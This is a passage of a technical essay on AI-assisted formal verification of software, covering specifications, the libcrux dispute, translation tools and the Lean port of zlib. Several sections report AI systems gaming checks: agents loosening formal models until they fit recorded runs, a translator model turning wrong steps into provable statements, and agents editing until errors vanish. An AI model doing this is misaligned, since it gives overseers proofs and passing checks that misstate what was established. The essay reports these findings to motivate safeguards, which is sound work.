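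The component to verify should be the part most exposed to hostile input. ARIA's example for SSH starts with the code that reads incoming packets, sets up the connection and checks the user's identity. A complete replacement server is a later goal, and the proof assumes that the encryption routines and the operating system kernel are correct. If the component shares memory with unverified C code, a bug in that code can overwrite the component's data, and the proof then no longer guarantees how the component behaves. To prevent this, the team has to isolate the component or at least prove memory safety for the rest of the code.

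Checking only the design, as AWS does with TLA+, avoids the problem of code size, because the work required depends on the number of states in the formal model. This suits systems where the main danger is that several machines will fail to coordinate, but it misses coding errors, which are usually the main danger in a program that reads untrusted files.

A team must also decide whether to verify the existing code or write a replacement. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls it "foolish" to have AI agents generate verified replacements for popular open-source programs wholesale. Much of what those programs are supposed to do is recorded only in old emails, bug reports and their developers' memories. An agent without this material can prove its replacement correct and still break systems that rely on the old behaviour.

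The verification researcher Adam Chlipala replied that recovering specifications from old code won't matter much in the long run. His example is the control software of a nuclear power plant. Engineers who want to replace one program must reconstruct what its designers intended decades ago, but an AI that redesigned the whole plant could start from the simpler requirement of producing electricity safely. He may be right eventually, but this doesn't much help someone who has to secure an existing plant next year.

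Another reply to the essay gives more immediately useful advice, which is to choose a boundary that is easy to specify. Nobody can write down everything Linux should do, but the rule for a sandbox (a confined area for untrusted programs) is short: no program inside can write to a file outside. A team could make a small set of changes to Linux and prove that this rule holds, specifying the rest of the system's behaviour only where the proof needs it. The proof would still need a formal model of the hardware, and the commenter notes that nobody has released a complete one for any hardware in production use.

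Replacing code with a verified version is realistic when the code has a published standard and a good set of tests. Where users depend on undocumented behaviour, verifying the existing code is safer, though usually harder.

### Critical components or everyday applications

Most funders and verification companies start with small, critical components. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an essay from the US formal methods company Galois, names memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries. Many systems depend on such components, and their purpose is fairly easy to state. They also have few connections to other software, so the proof needs fewer assumptions. The programme page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight funded projects, whose targets include the code on millions of Android devices.

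Others would rather start with everyday applications such as messaging apps, notes apps and online shops. There are far more of these, and their developers rarely have specialists to check them, whereas the people who build trading systems or flight controls already have careful methods. Everyday applications are also harder to verify. A typical one connects to a database, a payment company and several other outside services, and its correct behaviour is often unclear. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, writes that designers of software in general cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use it. If anticipating these problems is the hard part, success with a tidy cryptographic library is little evidence that verification will work for most software.

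Both sides accept that everyday applications are harder to verify, but they disagree about whether to start with them. For a first project, the argument for critical components is stronger, because a team that is still learning needs a clear specification and every verified component benefits the applications that run on it. But a verified kernel won't stop an online shop from showing one customer another customer's orders, because the shop's own code has to enforce that rule.

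An everyday application can therefore be a sensible target if the team picks one narrow property whose violation would have serious consequences. Facebook took a similar approach with lighter tools. *Formal Methods From Academia to Practice*, by Huisman, Gurov and Malkis, describes how the company checks its mobile apps for memory errors and other common bugs. The apps are not safety-critical, but more than a billion people use them, so failures are very expensive.

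### Checks to make before starting

A team should settle four practical matters with the intended users before it begins the proof.

- Interface compatibility. Can existing programs call the verified version without changes? If not, every user must rewrite code to adopt it, as with miTLS. ARIA favours drop-in replacements and additions to software that is already in wide use.
- Speed. How slow can the new version be before users reject it? The team should measure the current code on realistic work and agree on a limit. It can then choose algorithms that meet the limit before proving anything about them.
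- Build systems. Does the verified code need a different compiler, and does it run on every processor and operating system that the users support? An early trial with an unverified prototype will usually reveal these problems.
- Maintainers' consent. Will the people who look after the software accept the verified code, and who will repair its proofs when they add a feature?

Consent may be hardest to get from the maintainers of popular open-source projects, because AI has already increased their workload. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl and its library libcurl, received 45 vulnerability reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. A maintainer in his position may not welcome a large body of proofs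 from strangers, even if the proofs are good.

The Rust programming language's standard library offers a better precedent. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that contributors wrote hundreds of proofs by hand in the first year. These proofs led the language team to accept contracts (preconditions and postconditions written next to the code) as an experimental feature. When manual work stalled around October 2025, AWS engineers built a tool that sets up further checks automatically without changing the library's source code.

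Consent is easier to get when the code's owner does the verification. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs about the company's cryptographic library, which Windows and Azure Linux use. Microsoft controls the library and both products, so it can decide for itself whether to ship the verified code.

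## Writing and testing the specification

seL4's developers spent half a person-year on specifications and 11 on the proof that the C code meets them. AI agents are now shrinking the larger figure. The smaller one will not shrink as easily, because it pays for decisions about what the software should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has already moved to the specification and the assumptions behind it.

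Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* distinguishes software that would take a lot of work to verify from software that nobody knows how to specify. GCC, a widely used C compiler, is in the first group, because CompCert's developers have shown how to verify a compiler. A web browser is in the second. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, Galois expects engineers to verify every compiler and microkernel quickly, then get stuck on the software they don't know how to specify.

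### Finding out what the software should do

When Galois asks clients for a specification, it may get a two-slide presentation or 7,000 pages of loosely structured requirements. When Galois points out that the code departs from the document, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter, or that the developers changed that behaviour six months ago. Galois may also ask whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour and find that the client has never thought about it. Other requirements exist only in issue threads or in the habits of users who depend on what the program happens to do.

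Sometimes the sources cannot be reconciled. PDF has a well-maintained standard and a huge number of example files. But users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader repairs malformed files, each in a slightly different way. Galois worked on a formal specification of PDF for several years under a DARPA programme. For most files in a large collection, nobody could say whether they were good or bad. The resulting specification doesn't match what real PDF readers do or capture an agreed view of what they should do.

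A team writing a specification should expect to make some decisions itself as well as collect existing ones. An AI agent can search the standard, the tests, the documentation and the issue threads, and list candidate rules with the passage each one came from. Tests are a good place to start because, according to Galois, they are often the closest thing to a formal specification. However, each test covers only one input or scenario. When two sources conflict, or the code does something that none of them cover, someone with authority over the software has to choose the rule.

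This work can be useful before anyone proves anything. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit for building agents. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs.

### Properties, assumptions and attackers

Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a concurrent queue, which several parts of a program use at the same time to pass items to each other. The team might want to prove that the queue is memory-safe, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled part can never block the others, and each of these is a separate theorem. The team must also decide whether to assume that the computer never runs out of memory, which operations to treat as uninterruptible, and whether code that the queue calls may call the queue again. Each assumption becomes a precondition that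 callers must respect or an addition to the trusted base, so the team should write it down where users will see it.

For security, the team also has to state which inputs attackers choose, which components they already control and what they can observe. It is easy to forget that they may observe running time. Slides from the OpenSSL Conference describe a check on cryptographic code in Rust that forbids operations whose running time could depend on a secret, such as dividing a secret number. While verifying their own code, the developers discovered KyberSlash, a timing leak of this kind in several other implementations of the same encryption scheme. The check works on source code, so it doesn't cover leaks that the compiler or the processor introduces.

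However, the team doesn't have to list every attack. Chlipala (2018) presented this as an underrated advantage of verification in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, and *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* sets out the argument. Suppose a program provably meets its specification on every input, and the specification forbids at least one behaviour that the programming language can express. If an attacker could send an input that made the system run code of the attacker's choice, that code could produce the forbidden behaviour and violate the specification. The proof rules that out, so no such input exists, whatever technique the attacker uses.

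The specification can be quite weak. The essay describes an internet service that adds positive numbers, with a specification that requires only that the outputs be positive. An attacker who could run arbitrary code on the service could make it return zero, so a proof that the service meets the specification rules out every such attack, even though the specification doesn't mention buffer overflows or code injection.

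But the weak specification excludes only a complete takeover. A bug that only lets an attacker change the answer from 5 to 7 doesn't violate it, because the service still returns a positive number. The proof must also extend down to the level at which the attack works, unlike the first section's proof about abstract lists. The essay acknowledges that a specification covering only outputs does not rule out timing leaks. The essay also claims some protection against poisoned training data, but only where the learned component is an implementation detail that the specification never mentions. Where a system's main task depends on what a neural network has learned, engineers cannot prove in advance that the network will not behave unexpectedly.

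### Can specifications be reused?

If each project has to write its own specification, verification will spread slowly. Evan Miyazono therefore advocates libraries of specifications that apply to many systems. His organisation, Atlas Computing, is also developing an AI tool for generating, reviewing and validating specifications, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Windham*, a profile of its technology chief.

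Critics reply that a property only has meaning in terms of a particular program's operations. A prover cannot check a general property such as "No customer can spend the same money twice" until someone states which function calls count as spending and where the program stores the balance. Writing down these details may be most of the work. Kim (2026), in a keynote at a programming languages conference, takes a middle position. She proposes collecting recurring patterns of properties as skeletons that engineers would fill in for each system.

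The critics' objection holds for most business software but is weaker where many programs share a language or a standard. The Rust compiler already enforces one reusable specification, memory safety, on every program written in the safe part of the language. Developers can likewise check every implementation of a published encryption standard against one formal version of that standard. For the rules of a particular online shop, a library can probably offer no more than Kim's skeletons.

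### An impossible assumption

AI systems can now draft specifications, and their mistakes can be hard to see. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave several of them a deliberately wrong piece of reasoning: 3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. An AI system called Kimina, which translates mathematics into Lean, produced this:

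```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

In words, for every natural number x, if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51. The original statement didn't restrict x to natural numbers. No power of 3 with a natural exponent equals 5, so the assumption can never hold. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will accept a proof of the false claim. When the input had the correct answer, 45, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

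A simple check catches this by dropping the conclusion and having a prover either find a value that satisfies the assumptions or prove that none exists. Here it can prove that none exists, because 3^1 is too small, 3^2 is too large and no natural number lies between 1 and 2. The theorem is therefore vacuous, and someone must correct the translation. If x is a real number instead, the assumption holds when x is about 1.465. Then 3^(x+2) is 45, and the prover can refute the claim.

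Vacuous specifications have also hidden bugs in deployed software. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, cites a verified smart contract (a program that handles money on a blockchain) at Notional Finance. In January 2022 the company found that the contract allowed double spending. The proof had succeeded despite the bug because part of the specification was vacuous. People who inspected the specification by hand had missed this flaw.

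Finding a value that satisfies the assumptions is only a minimum check. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) shows that a specification can score perfectly on its output conditions while its precondition excludes every input the program needs to handle. A team should therefore test the precondition on real inputs, including awkward ones.

### How often AI systems get specifications wrong

Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems and had an AI alter each one so that it no longer followed. They had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean and an automatic prover try to prove or refute the translations. All four systems specially trained for translation often turned wrong steps into true statements. Goedel, the best of the four at translating correct steps, generally did this most, probably because its training rewarded statements that Lean could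 prove. Four general-purpose AI models, including Claude Opus 4.7, made the mistake much less often.

This matters for software because customers' requirements contain errors too. If an AI silently repairs a contradiction, the customer never learns there was a decision to make. The method can also miss bad translations. A system that translated every correct step as 0 = 0 and every wrong one as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

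In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to overall faithfulness, using 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 87.2% of them into Lean that compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5% and 60.5% for the same study. Human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and considered 13 of them faithful. They also found a few errors in a sample of accepted translations. Allowing for mistakes in both directions, about 61% of the statements had faithful translations. Lean's error messages helped the agent get more statements to compile. Nearly half of those extra statements failed the faithfulness test, so an agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear may end up with a different theorem.

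Newer AI models do much better on these statements. One of the two judges accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of those by GPT-5.2 working without tools. A closer review of the newer models' 54 rejected translations found real errors in only four.

Textbook theorems are already precise, though. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, tested specifications for programs, using 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. AI agents had to write a precondition and a postcondition for each problem in Verus, the verifier for Rust. Agarwal and colleagues then ran the specifications on concrete cases, many of which came from contestants trying to break each other's programs. They illustrate the four possible errors with a function that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0,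 or −1 if the number is absent:

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Forbids repeated numbers, so it excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | A program that fails on such lists can pass |
| Precondition too loose | Allows the unsorted list [3, 2, 3] | A correct program may fail |
| Postcondition too strict | Does not allow −1 | A correct program fails |
| Postcondition too loose | Accepts position 3 for the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], though the first is at 1 | A wrong program can pass |

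The first and last errors are the dangerous ones. The other two make a proof fail, so someone will probably investigate.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex did so for 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%, and three open models for 21.5% to 25.5%. Current agents would probably score higher, because the developers have since released stronger models and each agent had a budget of only $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The study's comparison of specification with programming is less likely to become outdated. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and found that it could write a correct Python program for 153 of them, so skill at programming is weak evidence of skill at specification.

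### Reviewing and testing a specification

The usual safeguard is for an expert to read the specification, but this works less well than you might expect for such a short text. Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, including an encryption library from AWS. One reason is that a reviewer who has just read the requirement tends to read it into the formula. *claimcheck* (2026) avoids this by having one AI model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. People can do the same, and a customer who can't read Lean can take part in the comparison.

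AI reviewers are useful as a first filter but should not make the final decision. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but were wrong. Tests found the errors in all 49.

Besides checking that the assumptions can hold, a team can run the specification on examples. The specification should accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, and testing it on wrong ones is particularly important. When Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Codex only on cases that a specification should accept, its success rate was 76.6%, almost 19 percentage points higher than on the full set. A computer can generate many of these examples. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that generated tests exposed overly loose specifications in 10%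 of the cases in leading benchmarks for verified code.

Another test is to break the code on purpose and see whether the proof still succeeds. For the sorting function, an engineer could replace the body with code that returns the empty list. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too loose. Google DeepMind's Signal project put old bugs back into the code for a similar test.

A failed proof is harder to interpret, because proofs also break after harmless edits. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested AI-written specifications on only incorrect programs, so every faithful specification should have led to a failed proof. Many proofs did fail, but often because the specification was wrong or the checker reached no conclusion. The engineer should therefore look for a specific input on which the broken program violates the specification.

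Goldweber and colleagues change the specification instead of the code. Their tool makes the specification slightly stricter and reruns the existing proof. Suppose the sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, while the code is a correct insertion sort. If the tool adds the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input, and the proof still succeeds, then the code has a useful property that the original specification did not require. The tool can discard many irrelevant changes automatically, but a person must decide whether the omission was deliberate.

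### The libcrux dispute

In February 2026, Cryspen and Symbolic Software argued publicly about how much had been established by the proofs for libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library in Rust. Cryspen described the library as formally verified, and Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen's claim to offer "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits, published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries on 5 February.

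Some of these were serious. One library numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter that could silently return to zero, causing the library to reuse a value that must never repeat under the same key. Depending on the cipher, an attacker could then forge messages or read them. Another flaw let an attacker force the shared secret to zero by submitting a special public key. A third let one malformed message crash the program.

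Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Some of libcrux's code comes from the verified library HACL*. Cryspen had also verified many core modules of its new code for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, an encryption scheme and a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It had not verified the hand-written Rust interfaces around these routines, the processor-specific operations they rely on, or the timing of the compiled code. Bhargavan discussed two bugs, both in unverified code, and said that nobody had found any in the verified code. He had introduced one of the bugs himself, in code that his test machines never ran.

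This matched his experience with HACL*. In nine years, its developers had twice found errors in their specifications, but users more often found bugs in the small amount of unverified C code around the verified routines.

Symbolic Software answered with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs" and describes three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. The simplest concerns a function that expands a compressed number x of d bits by computing x × 3329 / 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, one adds half the divisor before dividing, then discards the remainder. The divisor here is 2^d, so the specification should have added 2^(d−1). It added 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down and belongs in the compression function, where the divisor is 3329. For a one-bit zero, the specification therefore gives (0 + 1664)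 / 2 = 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software exaggerates slightly in saying that the specification is wrong for every input, since both formulas give 0 for an 11-bit zero.

The second error was a missing conversion in the encryption specification. ML-KEM stores polynomials in two forms, and the specification added polynomials in one form to a polynomial in the other. The third was a lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, always fit in a single bit.

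Symbolic Software found that the Rust code was correct where the two specifications were wrong. A complete proof would have failed and exposed the disagreement, but the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. It also skipped slow proofs by default, including the one for the false lemma, and no automated run in the repository enabled them. Cryspen's documentation still listed this code as fully verified, and Bhargavan had written that all the code must be reverified after every change. Running the specification on a one-bit zero would have revealed the first error without any proof.

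Bhargavan's statement that nobody had found bugs in the verified code was defensible if "code" meant the Rust that users run. But customers would take "verified" to mean that this Rust had been proved correct, and the proofs had not established that. The worst vulnerabilities were in unverified code, and even perfect ML-KEM proofs would not have prevented them.

In *Verification Theatre*, Symbolic Software's paper on the case, Kobeissi (2026) eventually counted thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in Signal. A flyingpenguin blog post strongly on Kobeissi's side, *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, reports that Cryspen later filed its own security advisories and rated the flaws as severely as he had. It quotes Bhargavan as conceding that "we did not do great with these advisories."

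Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether automated builds ran the proofs. A buyer can check both without reading a proof, by asking which modules the proofs cover and which results the build assumes without proof, and by requesting the log of the last complete run.

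## Connecting the proof to the code that runs

To verify libcrux, Cryspen uses a tool called Hax to translate the Rust code into F*, a language designed for verification. The proofs are about this translation, not directly about the Rust that users run. Every verification project has to deal with such a gap between its formal model and the running code.

There are four main ways to connect a proof to the code that runs. Each requires the team to trust the specification, the proof checker and the hardware, plus whatever the second column lists.

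| Approach | What else the team must trust | Main cost | How a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate existing code with a tool | The translator and the compiler | Building the translator, and working around code it can't handle | Often only through tests, but one repair corrects every translation |
| Rewrite the code as a formal model, by hand or with AI | Whoever wrote the formal model, and the compiler | Months by hand, hours with AI | Only through comparison with the running program |
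| Write the program in the proof assistant's own language | That language's compiler and runtime | Replacing the existing program, possibly with a slower one | Crashes or wrong results in the running program |
| Prove facts about the compiled machine code | A formal model of the processor's instructions | Separate proofs for each type of processor | Tests on real chips |

### Translating existing code with a tool

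Microsoft uses a translator for the Rust code in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes the two tools that do the translation. Charon extracts a simplified form of the program from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas turns it into Lean functions.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) explains the main translation rules. If a Rust function changes a variable in place, the Lean function takes the old value and returns the new one. This is safe because Rust guarantees that nothing else can access the variable in the meantime. A loop becomes a function that calls itself. Every arithmetic operation returns either a number or a failure, because a Rust program may stop when a number grows too large for its storage.

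Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a function simplified from the encryption scheme ML-KEM. It replaces a 64-bit number x with its remainder after division by 3329:

```
quotient = (x × 1290168) / 2^32, rounded down
x        = x − quotient × 3329
```

For x = 5000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1671. The Lean theorem is that whenever x is less than 2 × 3329, the function finishes without a failure and returns the right remainder. The proof must rule out overflow in both multiplications and a negative result in the subtraction, because each is a possible failure in the Lean version. Without the limit on x, the theorem would be false, because a large enough x makes the first multiplication overflow.

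Ho and colleagues estimate that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust when AI agents write the proofs. They verified 16,700 lines, including some experimental code that Microsoft doesn't ship. Errors in the program showed up as proofs that the agents could not complete. For example, one function should return 255 if two lists of 16-bit numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. It shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16, so it returned a value other than 0 for some unequal lists, which could reveal information about a secret.

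Aeneas doesn't support raw pointers or concurrency, so people must write models by hand for functions that use them. The SymCrypt proofs assume that its function for wiping secrets from memory sets every element to zero. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) report similar limits in Aeneas and Hax, and they sometimes rewrote a function in a form that the tool could translate. The proof is then about the rewritten function, so someone has to check that this function matches the original.

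### Proving the translator correct

Tolmach and Klaus note that proving a translator correct is a large but well-understood job, which CompCert's developers did for a C compiler. The proof proceeds one language construct at a time.

Suppose a tiny language has only constants and addition, and a program stops with an error if any sum exceeds 255. The translator turns a + b into the instructions for a, then the instructions for b, then an instruction that adds the two results and fails if the sum exceeds 255. We want to prove that every translated program behaves like the original.

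A constant's translation behaves like the original. For a + b, we assume that the translations of a and b behave like their originals. If a or b fails in the original, its translation fails too, so both versions of the sum fail. Otherwise both versions add the same two numbers, and they either get the same result or both fail because the sum exceeds 255. Every program in this language consists of constants joined by finitely many additions, so the claim holds for all of them by induction. A proof for a real language needs a case for every construct, and loops need a further induction on the number of passes.

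If the translator used Lean's unlimited whole numbers instead, the last case of the proof would fail, because the original program would stop when it tried to add 200 and 100, while the translation would return 300.

Researchers have done part of this work for Aeneas. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) cites a proof that the method behind Aeneas correctly represents how programs in Charon's simplified form use memory. But Ho and colleagues still list Charon and Aeneas among the programs they have to trust.

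Hax has no comparable proof for its translation steps, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) demonstrates several ways a proof made with Hax can mislead. One demonstration uses the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. Hax's F* library declared only that rotation takes a number and returns a number, not which number it returns. A faulty version that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places would therefore have passed verification.

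Another demonstration concerns overflow, which Rust handles differently depending on how a program is compiled. Programs compiled for debugging stop when a number overflows, but the release versions that users run wrap around by default, so 250 + 10 becomes 4 in an 8-bit number. Hax models only the debugging behaviour. A proof that no overflow occurs covers both versions, so the difference matters only when unverified code calls the function with inputs that its precondition excludes. The function then crashes in the model but returns a wrong answer to the user.

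Symbolic Software wrote these programs to expose weaknesses in Hax, so they are not evidence of bugs in libcrux. It considers several of the weaknesses easy to repair, including the missing definition of rotation. Once developers correct a rule in a mechanical translator, the correction applies to every program that uses the rule, whereas an AI that translates each program afresh can repeat the mistake.

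### Formal models written by AI

An AI agent can read code in almost any language and write a formal model of it. It can also leave out irrelevant detail. Engineers often want this for distributed systems, because a line-by-line translation would have too many states to check. But the agent may leave out something that matters, such as an error path, and proofs about the model will still succeed.

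*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on this task by asking them for TLA+ models of eleven real pieces of software, from a 213-line operating-system lock to ZooKeeper, which coordinates groups of servers. The benchmark checked whether each formal model had valid syntax, whether the model checker TLC could run it, and whether it satisfied the invariants that the real system should satisfy. To measure conformance, the benchmark recorded the steps the real system took when run and tested whether the formal model allowed them.

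In their 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 modelled the lock perfectly but did much worse on Etcd, a database that uses the Raft algorithm to keep copies of its data consistent across servers. The best formal model of Etcd reproduced only 15% of the code's recorded actions without error. Newer AI systems did better, but a large gap remained. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a 2026 SIGOPS post by the same team, reports that leading AI models average nearly 100% on syntax, about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants.

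The team had become suspicious when Claude wrote a polished formal model of Etcd that passed the syntax check and ran in TLC. The model turned out to be essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper, and it had little to do with how Etcd divides its work into steps or stores its state. Checking it could therefore reveal errors in the Raft algorithm but would miss most errors specific to Etcd.

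The mistakes can also be subtler. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each keeps only the latest vote from every other server. The formal model that Claude Sonnet wrote also kept the earlier votes, a common pattern in textbooks. After a server changed its vote, the formal model contained both votes, which never happens in the real system.

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents correct a formal model to match recorded runs of the code, they tend to loosen it until it fits. One agent, working on a storage system called Kudu, changed the formal model so that a delayed message could erase entries that the servers had already committed. The formal model then matched the recorded run, but it allowed data loss that the real code prevents. The Specula tool therefore rechecks the invariants after each repair, and this repair violated the invariant that servers must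 agree on committed entries.

With these checks, Specula got full marks for conformance and invariants on SysMoBench's tasks, according to SIGOPS. Cheng and colleagues used it to find 249 bugs in 48 systems. They reported 89 of them, and developers had confirmed 68 by the time of writing. Specula reproduces each bug in the real code, so these findings don't depend on the formal model being accurate. But when Specula finds no bugs, that result is only as reliable as the model, and recorded runs cover only what the system happened to do. In one SysMoBench test, a lock operation had no results because no recorded run used it.

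### Differential fuzzing

If the formal model can itself run as a program, engineers can give it and the real program the same generated inputs and compare the outputs, a technique called differential fuzzing. Amazon uses it to compare the Lean and Rust versions of Cedar, its language for access rules. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes generating millions of access requests, policies and sets of user data. If the two versions disagree, at least one is wrong. The developers also keep a selection of inputs and rerun them as the code changes.

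This takes far less work than proving a translator correct, and it works however the formal model was produced. But it is still testing, so what it finds depends on the inputs. For example, SymCrypt's code for the hash function SHA-3 had an error that affected callers who requested the output in pieces. If one piece ended partway through an 8-byte block, the next piece could contain wrong bytes. Tests that requested all the output at once could never have found this. Microsoft's engineers found it through differential testing. The verification work revealed it independently, because the AI agent could not complete the proof for pieces that start in the middle of a block.

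Agreement is also weaker evidence when the same AI wrote both versions, because it may have misunderstood the requirement in the same way twice.

### zlib in Lean

A team can avoid translation by writing the program in the proof assistant's own language. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so the team can prove properties of the same definitions that Lean's compiler turns into a running program. The largest test of this approach with AI so far is the Lean version of the compression library zlib.

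*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, by Lean's chief architect Leonardo de Moura, describes how Claude ported zlib to Lean (de Moura, 2026). Claude first wrote a readable version, which passed the original library's tests, and then proved theorems about it. Work also began on a faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one. The port took about a week and needed 32,000 lines of proof, according to AI Engineer (2026). Senjak (2018) had already written a compressor in Coq and proved that decompression reverses compression, but had trouble with memory use and speed.

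The main theorem about the Lean version is, in simpler notation:

> for every byte array d and compression level n:
> if size(d) < 2^30, then decompress(compress(d, n)) = success(d)

The limit of 2^30 bytes is one gibibyte, and nothing about compression requires it. De Moura explains that it comes from the "fuel" in the AI's proof. Fuel is a counter that goes down at each step and stops the computation at zero, which makes it obvious that a function will finish. The proof has to show that the fuel doesn't run out too early, and the AI chose a size limit that made this possible. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. The theorem doesn't cover a two-gibibyte backup file, for example.

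The proof also covers only data that the Lean compressor produced, so it doesn't establish how the decompressor handles a damaged or malicious file. It doesn't apply to the C version of zlib that most devices use, either. The evidence that the Lean and C versions behave alike is that both pass the same tests.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt by the blogger kirancodes to break the Lean version. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then told Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code, but they exposed two bugs outside it.

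One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. This code read a size from the file and requested that much memory without checking the file's real length. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes could therefore crash the program.

The more serious bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that handles memory and files for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, because each array starts with a 24-byte header. It computed this sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps around to 0 at 2^64. If a ZIP file listed its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes long, the sum was 2^64 + 23, which wrapped around to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, too few even for the header, and then allowed up to 2^64 − 1 bytes of the file to be written there.

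The theorem was still true, because it is about Lean's definitions of *compress* and *decompress*, and those still undo each other. In the logic, a byte array is a sequence of bytes and has no location in memory that could overflow. The failure was in the runtime, which is part of the trusted base. It affected every Lean program, verified or not, that let an attacker choose how many bytes to read from a file.

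The developers fixed the overflow in version 4.29.1, on 14 April, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). They also added checks to the related code, so similar overflows should now crash the program. An attacker may still be able to stop the program this way but should no longer be able to overwrite its memory.

Other projects generate C code from a verified program, which replaces one trusted component with another. Bhargavan says that HACL* consists of 245,000 lines of F*, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Users of HACL* have to trust that tool and, for the C code, a C compiler.

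### Proofs about machine code

A proof about the machine instructions removes the need to trust the compiler. Ho and colleagues describe two examples in cryptography. Amazon's library contains ML-KEM routines in assembly with proofs of functional correctness, and Apple has proved that its assembly routines for ARM processors are equivalent to the C code they replace. Apple's proofs for the signature scheme ML-DSA don't cover messages of every length because one of the tools can't handle them, so Apple's engineers tested that part instead.

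These proofs take more work because they must account for registers and memory addresses, and each type of processor needs new ones. The benefit is speed as well as assurance. In Ho and colleagues' measurements, the fastest verified version of ML-KEM was written in Jasmin, a language close to assembly whose compiler also has a machine-checked proof. That version encrypted and decrypted keys two to three times as fast as Microsoft's C code.

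Instead of trusting the compiler, we have to trust a formal model of what each instruction does. If that model is wrong, the proof may still succeed. Ho and colleagues faced the same problem on a smaller scale because SymCrypt's Rust code calls some special processor instructions directly. They wrote formal models for 133 operations, mostly by copying the manufacturers' descriptions line by line, and compared the models with real processors where they could.

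### What formal models of machines leave out

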